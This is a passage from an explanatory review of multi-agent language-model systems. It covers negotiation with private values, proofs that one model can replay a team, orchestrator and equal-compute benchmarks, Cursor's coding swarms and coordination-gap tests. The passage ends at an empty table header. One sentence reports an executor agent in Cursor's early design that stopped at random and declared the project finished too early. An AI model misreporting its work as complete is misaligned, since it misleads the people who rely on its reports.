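where v is the most the buyer would pay, c is the least the seller would take and p is the price. In the chair sale, with limits of $95 and $85, a price of $90 scores 1 and a price of $94 scores 0.36. GPT-5.1's average score among completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With only two messages, an offer and an answer, GPT-5.1 sellers who knew the buyer's limit took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they had to answer one. For the chair, 97.3% would mean a price of about $94.73.

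Exact values reduced gains more in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers all named a price at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gain with a hint and 64.1% with exact values, and Grok 4.7 agents fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many offers fell below the asking prices. When agents swapped two kinds of goods, the effect depended on the model. GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, where good trades are much harder to spot, exact values helped nine of the ten models. This fits the pattern in the older experiment. Knowing the other side's values helps agents find a deal, but it can also lead them to demand a larger share of the gain.

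Erdogan and colleagues also came close to testing an omniscient planner. In one set of runs, another copy of the model acted as a mediator. It was told to maximise the total gain and proposed a single trade, which each agent could privately accept or reject. The mediator got close to the maximum when given exact values, whereas agents that bargained directly in the same markets did better with only a hint than with exact values. A central planner can therefore make good use of information that self-interested agents handle badly.

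Handling private information remains difficult even for cooperative agents. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put three to five agents in workplace scenarios where each had to share certain facts with the right colleague and keep others secret. Of the six models tested, GPT-5 had the highest combined score, 62%. More capable models seem to cope better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining with private information, found that how much of the possible gain the agents achieved depended on their capability. The gap between scripts and separate agents has probably narrowed since GPT-3.5, but there are no figures showing by how much.

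### When one model is provably enough

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (January 2026) looks at teams of agents that work together on one task. Each agent has a base model, a role prompt and a set of tools. At each step, a program picks an agent based on the history so far, and that agent runs one turn of its loop, which adds a message and any tool result to the history. The complete history is the transcript, H.

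The paper's Proposition 1 says that a single agent can produce the same transcripts by playing the roles one after another in one conversation. It needs all of the following:

- Every role runs on the same base model with the same settings for choosing words.
- At each step, the single agent gets the same role prompt and the same visible history as the separate agent would have had.
- Tools always return the same result for the same input.
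- The choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
- The model chooses its words by a fixed rule, such as always taking the likeliest one, or both versions use the same random numbers.

Then H(single) and H(multi) have the same probability distribution, meaning that every possible transcript is equally likely in both versions.

The proof goes step by step. Both versions start with the same task. If their histories match after some number of steps, the program picks the same role in both, and the same model receives the same prompt and history, so it writes the same message. Any tool also returns the same result. The histories therefore still match after the next step, and so on until the end. If the two versions used separate random numbers, individual runs would differ, but each transcript would still be equally likely in both versions.

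A single agent can also be cheaper. A model can store its intermediate calculations for text it has already read, in what engineers call a KV cache, and pick up from there. Let L(t) be the length of the text at step t, ΔL(t) the part that is new at that step, and g(t) the length of the model's reply. If separate agents can't share a cache, the costs are proportional to:

- separate agents: the sum of L(t) + g(t) over all steps
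- single agent: the sum of ΔL(t) + g(t) over all steps

For a task of 1,000 tokens and five steps that each add 200, the separate agents read 1,000 + 1,200 + 1,400 + 1,600 + 1,800 = 7,000 tokens in total, while the single agent reads 1,800.

The experiments compare scores and not transcripts. They use workflows from AFlow, an existing program that designs teams of agents automatically, and OneFlow, the paper's own version, which prefers fewer agents with longer prompts. With GPT-4o mini, the scores in per cent were:

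| Test | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

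A single agent matched or slightly beat the separate agents on every OneFlow workflow. On AFlow's workflows, it scored lower on four of six tests, by as much as 3.7 points. It reduced the estimated cost of AFlow's HotpotQA run from $1.44 to $0.53, assuming ideal caching. When the researchers measured running times on Qwen-3 8B, a model they could run themselves, using a single agent cut AFlow's time per problem only slightly, from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds, and increased OneFlow's from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds.

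The experiments didn't fully meet the proposition's conditions either. The single agent saw the whole conversation, while the separate agents had received less of it. In the Qwen test, AFlow's average input rose from 2,302 tokens with separate agents to 3,269 with one. The results therefore support a looser claim, that one agent does about as well as several copies of itself on shared tasks where no agent has private information. This is still a reason to be careful about attributing a team's score to its use of separate agents.

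### What breaks the equivalence

The proof fails most clearly when characters have private information. Suppose the seller's $85 and the buyer's $95 are in their role prompts, and one agent plays both parts in a single conversation. Once each character has had a turn, both numbers are in the context, and whichever character speaks next can use them. A programmer can prevent this by removing the other character's private text before every call, which gives each role a separate history. The proof then holds again, but the two characters are now separate agents rather than parts written by one agent that sees everything.

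Even the labels on a shared history can affect how agents behave. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) gave each of two agents a version of their conversation that marked every line as its own or its partner's, without changing the words or their order. These agents drifted less from their characters than agents that read a standard record of the dialogue, and they stopped echoing each other. Luo and Laban also prove that two separately prompted agents can reproduce anything that a writer with one fixed prompt can produce, because a researcher can give both agents that prompt. They add that this doesn't make the separate agents' dialogues better.

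One model also can't stand in for agents that run on different models, because it can't reproduce another model's choices just by taking on its role. In Erdogan and colleagues' swaps of two goods, when one side had more room to exploit the other, replacing a hint with exact values lowered the share of the possible gain by 9.6 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but raised it by between 10.8 and 23.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. A simulation in which one model played all four traders wouldn't show this difference. Mixing models doesn't always improve results. In a small trial in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a team that combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5% on DROP, while a team that used only Haiku scored 87.5%.

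Simultaneous action is hard to simulate with one model because it writes one word after another. If it writes the seller's sealed price first, that price is already in its context when it writes the buyer's, so the two can match far more easily than if they were set independently. Many trades failed in the auctions between Claude Opus 5.5 agents, and those failures depended on no agent seeing the other prices in time. To simulate such an auction with one model, the software has to hide each price until all of them are in.

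In a long simulation, two agents may remember different parts of the same past, and a single shared history can't match both. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulated agents, includes a Sotopia test of several memory designs. Agents without memory scored 8.85 on achieving their goals, and agents with a long-term memory scored 9.17. Agents with a very short memory scored highest on relationships. These differences are small, and the designs may have differed in other ways, but the differences wouldn't appear in a simulation where every agent remembers everything.

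Readers can struggle to tell which kind of simulation a study used. According to *Mind or Message?* (2026), the transcript alone doesn't show whether simulated agents are actually tracking what their partners want and know. Papers also don't always report how their conversations were generated. Zhou and colleagues had to search the code of a well-known simulated town, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, to learn that an early version generated its conversations in something like Script mode. They propose that every such study include a "simulation card" that records, among other things, what information each agent could see.

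## Does an orchestrator make a group of agents perform better?

In the rice market, the orchestrated run gained three times as much as the unlucky independent one, because the controller could read all ten numbers and only had to sort two short lists. Most jobs are harder to divide. In comparisons published since late 2025, orchestrators have helped most with jobs whose parts several agents can do at the same time, and have done the most harm where each step depends on the one before. Much of the advantage also shrinks or disappears when a single agent gets as much computing power as the team.

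### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues used their notation to set up an experiment, which covers 260 configurations in the revised version of their paper. Each configuration combines a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), a model, and either a single agent or one of the four team designs. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams normally had three working agents, and every design got the same tools and task instructions.

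The benchmarks cover answering questions meant for a junior financial analyst (Finance Agent), searching many web pages (BrowseComp-Plus), doing office chores with 16 tools (Workbench), completing command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench), fixing bugs from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified) and crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft). The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how far above or below it three of the team designs scored.

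| Benchmark | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Peers who debate | Isolated parallel agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

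These are relative changes, so +80.8% on Finance Agent means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The hybrid design, which adds some peer links to an orchestrator, gained 73.1% on finance and lost 39.1% on PlanCraft, the smallest loss of the four teams. Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all the results.

The orchestrator accounts for only part of the gain in the finance result. Peers with no orchestrator gained nearly as much, and isolated agents, which never exchanged a message, got about 70% of the same gain. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having several agents do research.

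### Why planning suffers

Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to see why the same designs did so well on finance and so badly in Minecraft. One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall, which takes six blocks of diorite. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall in three turns.

The orchestrated team splits this crafting task among three agents. One finds the recipe, which takes a single lookup. Another checks the inventory, which every agent can already see. The third does the crafting, the only step that needed its own agent. The team uses tokens to assign and report on these jobs, which leaves fewer for tracking the blocks. An inventory report also goes out of date as soon as an agent moves a block.

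In the finance runs, one agent could read news about regulation while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on the business. None of them had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and made little progress on any of them.

Finance Agent and PlanCraft had opposite results, even though they score almost the same on Kim and colleagues' complexity scale of 0 to 1 (0.407 and 0.419). The researchers conclude that whether a task's steps depend on each other matters more than how complex it is. The scale is weak evidence, though, because they based it partly on how well the teams had done.

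Coordinating agents also takes many more turns. A single agent needed 7.2 on average, isolated agents 11.4, debating peers 26.1, an orchestrated team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The hybrid team used about six times as many turns as the single agent but succeeded on slightly fewer tasks, 45.2% compared with 46.6%.

The paper describes the computing budgets as matched in both maximum iterations (turns of the agent's loop) and reasoning tokens, but its settings are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while an orchestrated team could take up to 45, with three agents taking three iterations each in up to five rounds. The single agent also had almost the same success rate as the team but about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the single agent performed about as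 well with fewer resources, and some of the gain on finance may come from using more computation.

### Two measures of error

Kim and colleagues report that isolated parallel agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This "trace-level" figure estimates, from token records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. It doesn't mean that the isolated agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On the same measure, debating peers score 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and orchestrated teams 4.4.

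The "task-level" measure is closer to what most readers would expect. It divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

(1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Isolated agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so isolated agents failed about 1.18 times as often (63.0% compared with 53.4%). The paper puts task-level amplification at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the overall averages, the ratio for orchestrated teams is 1.01, so they failed about as often as a single agent.

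An orchestrator caught some kinds of mistake. Agents left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, 24.1% when they worked in isolation, and 8.3% under an orchestrator. But orchestration brought a new kind of failure, in which agents misread messages or got conflicting assignments. This happened in 1.8% of cases in orchestrated teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

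The trace-level measure predicted success poorly once the researchers accounted for other features of the designs (p = 0.66). They also gave each design a single value for all six benchmarks, so the measure can't explain why the same design helps with finance and hurts in Minecraft.

### When extra agents stop paying

A rule for deciding in advance whether a team is worthwhile would be very useful. Kim and colleagues looked for one by fitting a regression, an equation that predicts success from features of the task, the model and the design. In simplified form, the part about adding agents is proportional to:

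0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the single agent's success, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, adding agents lowers the predicted score. Their explanation is that a good single agent leaves a team less to improve, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

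The results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench fit this surprisingly well. Whenever a model solved fewer than 45% of the tasks alone, at least one of its four teams did better. Among models at or above 45%, only GPT-5 gained from a team, from 65% to 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But these two benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so GPT-5's gain is a single task, and a typical score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Comparing a single agent with the best of four noisy team scores also favours the teams, especially if the single agent had an unlucky run.

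The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that produces it (coefficient −0.236) loses significance when they allow for results from the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105), and also when they correct for testing 19 terms at once (p = 0.084). The term that passes their checks shows only that systems of all kinds do better on tasks a single agent is good at.

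The 45% level is better treated as a rough description of these experiments than as a law, because some results don't fit it. Peers gained 5.6% on Workbench, where the single agent scored far above 45%, and the orchestrated team lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored below it. Claude Opus 4.6 later gained about three points from a multi-agent system on BrowseComp, from a much higher starting point, though the system probably used more tokens.

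The equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, where 1 would mean perfect predictions for configurations it hadn't seen and 0 would be no better than guessing the average. A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full equation is better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

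That success didn't carry over to newer models. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would do best with all three. Orchestrated teams or debating peers did best instead, raising GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. Even these models are about a year old. More capable agents may need an orchestrator less, but they may also make better orchestrators, and these results don't show which effect is larger.

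### The equal-compute objection

Three agents that each think for 1,000 tokens use three times as many tokens as a single agent with the same limit. The single agent might do just as well with 3,000 tokens, or with three attempts and a vote. A fair test of the design therefore has to use the same total number of tokens for both, and many claims about teams come from tests that didn't.

The best-known example is Anthropic's Research system of 2025, which reportedly outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a stock index. The lead agent divided the search among subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

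By the company's figures, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and the team used about 15 times as many, so the team probably used nearly four times as many as the single agent. The team's capacity to use more tokens helps a user who wants the list of board members and can pay for it, because a single agent may have no good way to use the extra tokens. But the 90.2% doesn't measure what orchestration adds when both use the same number of tokens.

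Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of team. They gave each system the same total limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes as it reasons before answering. The teams were a planner with workers that carried out the steps in order, workers on separate subtasks, workers with different roles, two debaters, and several agents that answered separately before a judge picked one answer. The questions required a chain of facts, such as finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then that town's population. The models were Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

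Their paper starts with a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's members write on the basis of C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

*I* stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because messages written from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. An agent with the full text could write the same messages to itself and answer from those, so in principle it can't do worse than agents that see only the messages.

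The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which models don't do. It also assumes that nothing in the messages comes from outside C. Subagents that search the web bring in pages the single agent never read, so the inequality doesn't apply to the board members. The agents in Tran and Kiela's experiment had no tools, so the experiment is a good test of the theory but a limited guide to agents that use tools.

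Averaged over the four models and two question sets, the results were:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The teams clearly outperformed the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. At the highest limits they nearly matched it, but they used far more of the tokens they were allowed. On one question set where both had a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single Qwen3 agent stopped after 1,307 on average and scored 26.3%, while the team with different roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%.

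Debate was the strongest team design overall. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 5,000-token limit, it scored 47.0% on the harder questions, against 41.9% for the single agent. Telling the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Token counts for Gemini are approximate because Google treats the limit as a guide.

Teams also did better relative to a single agent when Tran and Kiela damaged the model's reasoning before it wrote an answer. With 70% of the text masked or replaced by random tokens, the team that worked in steps beat the single agent. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences instead, the team didn't clearly win. This supports the idea that dividing the work helps when one agent can no longer use its context well.

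In their comparison of individual answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 of 1,175 questions right only as a single agent and 72 right only as a step-by-step team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names. It found some answers that the single agent missed but also strayed from the question more often.

Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. *PACE* (2026) pools results from earlier studies and finds that teams scored slightly lower than single agents on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams scored 0.032 lower in 358 comparisons with an agent that made one attempt, and 0.051 lower in 360 comparisons with an agent that could try several times. The difference was 0.012 in the 114 comparisons that controlled thinking tokens or iterations. One study supplied half of the first group, and giving every study equal weight shrinks that group's difference to 0.010.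 *PACE* also recommends giving the single agent an answer checker if the team gets one.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that agents carry out in a text-based world. An automatic search improved the prompts of both a team and a single agent. The team used two to three times as much computing as the single agent, but both scored 73.9%.

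Some evidence does favor teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares them with a single model that answers repeatedly and takes the most common answer. With roughly comparable computing, the single model reached 68.7%, debate 70.0%, and a layered team of five models 71.4%. The gains are small, and the largest came from mixing different models, which a single model can't reproduce no matter how much computing it uses.

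*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds that teams are easiest to justify when the agents really differ in permissions, models, sensors or owners, or have expertise that others can check. For example, a hospital and an insurer can't merge their agents just to save tokens.

### A fixed order instead of a boss

Equal-compute tests ask whether to use a team at all. Someone who has decided to use one must still choose how to run it, and an orchestrator is only one option. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising groups of 4 to 256 agents in more than 20,000 runs. She reports results for four main protocols:

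- **Coordinator:** one agent reads the task and assigns roles, and the others work in parallel.
- **Sequential:** the agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
- **Broadcast:** all the agents announce what they intend to do, read the announcements and then decide.
- **Shared:** all the agents choose and act at once, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks.

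The fixed order did best. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.875 for quality, 14% more than the coordinator's 0.767. Its lead was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The paper also reports a 44% lead over full autonomy, but that figure comes from a separate pilot with eight agents on the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini. In that pilot, the fixed order scored 0.724 and the shared protocol, which let all the agents choose at once, scored 0.503. The coordinator scored 0.640, still far better than the shared protocol.

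The protocols differ in what the agents can see as well as in who decides, so this result isn't clear evidence against using a coordinator. Under the coordinator, agents worked in parallel and couldn't read each other's results, while in the fixed order, the last of 16 agents could read 15 finished contributions. A coordinator that assigned the roles but had the agents work in turn might do just as well, but Dochkina doesn't report testing one.

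With a fixed order, the group is also close to a single agent playing a series of roles in one conversation if every member runs on the same model and reads everything written so far. In that case, a single agent can provably produce the same transcripts. Dochkina didn't run a single agent for comparison, so her results can rank the groups but can't show whether any of them did better than one agent would have.

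The effect of letting agents choose their own roles depended on the model. In another test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with self-chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with self-chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina takes this as a sign that agents need a certain level of capability to organise themselves, including the ability to recognise when they have nothing to add. Claude agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%, but two models are too few to locate a threshold. GLM-5 also scored 0.800 when its agents chose their own roles while working in a fixed order, compared with 0.713 when a coordinator assigned the roles, so even this weaker model did well with some freedom when its agents could read the finished work of others.

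The tests with 256 agents used GPT-4.1 mini on the simplest tasks. Quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, but both scores are close to the maximum of 1, which left little room for improvement. About 45% of the 256 agents did nothing.

All these scores come from a model that judged written answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The tasks were invented for the experiment, and a typical one was to plan a company's move to a stricter system of network security. Nobody carried out the plans, so a plan that reads well but would fail in practice could still score highly. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers and that people still need to check a sample.

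### Cursor's flat team and its planners

Software is a harsher test because bad code fails to run. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, spent months trying to get hundreds of agents to work on one program, and its engineer Wilson Lin has described the attempts in detail. His account is a case report with no control group, from a company with a product to sell, but it includes failures that a benchmark score would not show.

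*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes Cursor's first design, in which all the agents had equal status. They shared a file listing who was doing what, and a lock let only one agent edit it at a time. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change if another agent had edited the file since the first one read it. This was more robust, but the agents still picked small, safe jobs, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

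Cursor then separated planning from doing. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*, published in February, that this took several attempts. One version had a planner, an executor in charge of the workers, and a judge who decided whether to continue. This version was too rigid and had to wait for the slowest worker. In the next, one executor planned and managed everything. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early, apparently because it had too many duties.

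In the design that worked, a main planner divides the project and can hand whole areas to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker takes one task, uses its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it reports its findings and concerns to the planner that set the task. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work. Hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, though Lin later conceded that the result "fell far short of polished software."

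The flat team had to coordinate through one locked file and ran on models from 2025, so its failure doesn't prove that equal agents need an orchestrator. Anthropic's later team of five equal agents used messages and separate copies of the code instead, and it worked faster than a single agent.

In July, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reported a more controlled test. Cursor had its earlier planner-and-worker system and a rebuilt version each write a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, from the program's 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and didn't know about the test Cursor used to grade them. Both systems used the same models and had the same amount of time.

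After four hours, the rebuilt system had passed between 73% and 85% of the test, depending on the models, and the earlier one had passed between 11% and 77%. Every run of the rebuilt system eventually reached 100%. The changes included shared documents for design decisions, a neutral agent to settle conflicting edits, several kinds of review and a new version control system. In the earlier system, two planners could build the same component without information about each other, and one run ended up with three separate SQL packages.

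The choice of models mostly affected the cost. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Cursor reported no graded run by a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show how an orchestrated team compares with an agent working alone. Cursor has a larger financial stake in that comparison than it did in January, because SpaceX has bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

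### A score for the whole system

In all these experiments, the agents shared one goal, and the researchers graded the group's output. The grade therefore depended on the model, how the controller divided the work, the messages and the checks.

It is unclear whether the orchestrator or its subagents need the better model. Cursor puts its most capable models in charge and gives routine work to cheap ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found a slight advantage for the reverse. A weak Claude orchestrator with strong subagents scored 42%, against 37% for a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. The gap was also five points for Gemini models and two for OpenAI's. With 100 tasks, differences that small could be chance, and subagents may need to be more capable to search the web than to follow a detailed coding plan.

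Cursor's runs with Grok 4.5 show most clearly how much the system around a model can matter. Under the earlier version, the agents saved 68,000 changes in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 editing conflicts, and Cursor had to pause the run. In the rebuilt system, the same model passed 80% of the test in four hours and later all of it. Someone who saw only the first run might have concluded that Grok 4.5 couldn't build a database.

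## How much is lost when no agent sees the whole task?

Each of Cursor's workers saw only one task, but a planner above them decided how the tasks fitted together. If several people each send an agent into the same codebase with a request of their own, there may be no planner, and no agent has read all the requests. Researchers measure what this costs by running the same job twice with the same model. In one run, the single-agent oracle, one agent gets all the information and does all the work. In the other, two or more agents each get a part of it. The difference in success is the coordination gap:

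coordination gap = oracle's success rate − group's success rate

If a job is too hard for the model, both runs fail and the gap stays small. A ratio is also useful. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fall from 50% to 30% and a fall from 80% to 60% are both 20 points, but the first model has lost 40% of its solo success and the second 25%.

### Half a maze each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest version of this experiment. They generated 6×6 mazes, made two copies of each, and hid about half the squares in each copy, so that only the two together showed the whole maze. Psychologists' hidden-profile tasks similarly give each member of a group facts that the others lack. Two agents got one copy each and had to find a route by talking, agreeing on every move before making it. Nobody told them how to describe the maze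 or who should propose the next move.

A pair that reached the goal scored 1, and other pairs could get partial credit:

(a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go when the agents stopped. A pair that stopped two steps short in an eight-step maze scored 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes, both in pairs and alone. Each model worked alone once with the complete map and once with both half-maps. The second run is the fairer comparison with the pairs, because the lone agent has to combine the same two pieces. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with a complete map. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, and the drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

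Some failures had mundane causes. In one run, two Grok 3 agents identified squares by number pairs, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. A controller could have prevented this with one sentence of instructions. Davidson and colleagues deliberately left such instructions out, because agents from different companies can't count on anyone to write them.

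The score also depended on which agent spoke first. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, scored 0.77 with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini when o3 started the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 went first, it set out a coordinate system, stated where the route began and asked for the squares it couldn't see. When it went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a weak model replaced it, and the score still rose substantially. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have revealed the answer. When o3 joined a conversation already under way between two weak agents, it helped less the later it joined.

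### Two features in one program

CooperBench applies the same idea to software. Khatua and colleagues wrote 199 small features for 12 open-source libraries and combined them into 652 pairs. Each agent gets one feature, works on its own copy of the code and can't see its partner's assignment. It can send messages, which appear automatically in the partner's next prompt. Software then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The two features are always compatible, because the researchers wrote a version of the code that contains both.

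GPT-5 solved 315 of the 652 tasks (48%) working alone and 183 (28%) working in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 307 (47%) alone and 168 (26%) in pairs. The paper rounds both pair rates to 25% and calls them about half the solo rate.

The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks but not on harder ones. The gap is small on the hardest tasks partly because a lone agent almost never solves them, so a pair can't do much worse.

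Larger groups of agents succeeded less often. In a small trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent came with an extra feature, the task grew along with the group, so coordination may not explain the whole drop. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning physical tasks together, found a smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

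Most surprisingly, agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, yet it made no significant difference to their success. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks both with and without messages. Messages did help when the agents' work was combined with an ordinary merge, which fails if both agents have changed the same lines. At that stage, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20.4% of the time with messages and 13.9% without. The advantage disappeared when Khatua and colleagues then applied more forgiving merge methods, including a small model trained to clean up conflicts, because the software could mostly resolve the conflicts that messages had helped the agents avoid.

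In one case, two agents each had to add a different option to the same function in Jinja, a tool for filling in web page templates. One option controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as the same value, and the other reversed the order of the results. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. They never confirmed what the first option should do by default, made inconsistent choices and failed the task.

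### Requests from separate people

CooperBench agents know that they have a teammate and must avoid conflicts. In a real codebase, two developers may give their agents overlapping work without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with ParallACT, which contains 155 pairs of coding requirements. One requirement in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of real software tasks, and the other is a new request that a different developer could plausibly make. The researchers wrote 27 pairs by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the other 128 from those examples.

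In the 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to work together. For example, one agent might write a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Each piece looks fine on its own, but the program breaks when they are combined.

In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requirements involve changing the same code, but despite the name, one program can satisfy both. In one pair, both agents have to change the function that decides whether a name is valid in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. One has to make it reject a few reserved words and names with non-English characters, such as "křížek". The other has to add an option that accepts names with dots, such as "foo.bar". A programmer who knows both requirements can write one short function that meets them, but two programmers who each know only one will probably write functions that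 clash.

Mediratta and colleagues checked that every pair really needed coordination. A contradictory pair had to meet five conditions:

- The original code fails both sets of tests.
- Each requirement's reference solution passes its own tests.
- Applying both reference solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
- Merging them with Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, also fails.
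- A specially written joint solution passes.

A pair counted as complementary only if each reference solution failed the joint test alone and the two passed it together. The researchers also reviewed every pair by hand.

The researchers then varied when the agents worked, what they could see and whether they could exchange messages. When agents worked at the same time, the researchers combined their results in three ways and counted a success if any of the three passed.

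Claude Opus 4.8 ran on only 85 of the 155 pairs, made up of 50 of the full set's 85 contradictory pairs and 35 complementary pairs. Three open-weight models, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each ran on all 155 pairs in two different agent programs.

### From 62% to 16%

The table gives Opus 4.8's results. Costs are in tokens, weighted by price, with the oracle set at 1.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
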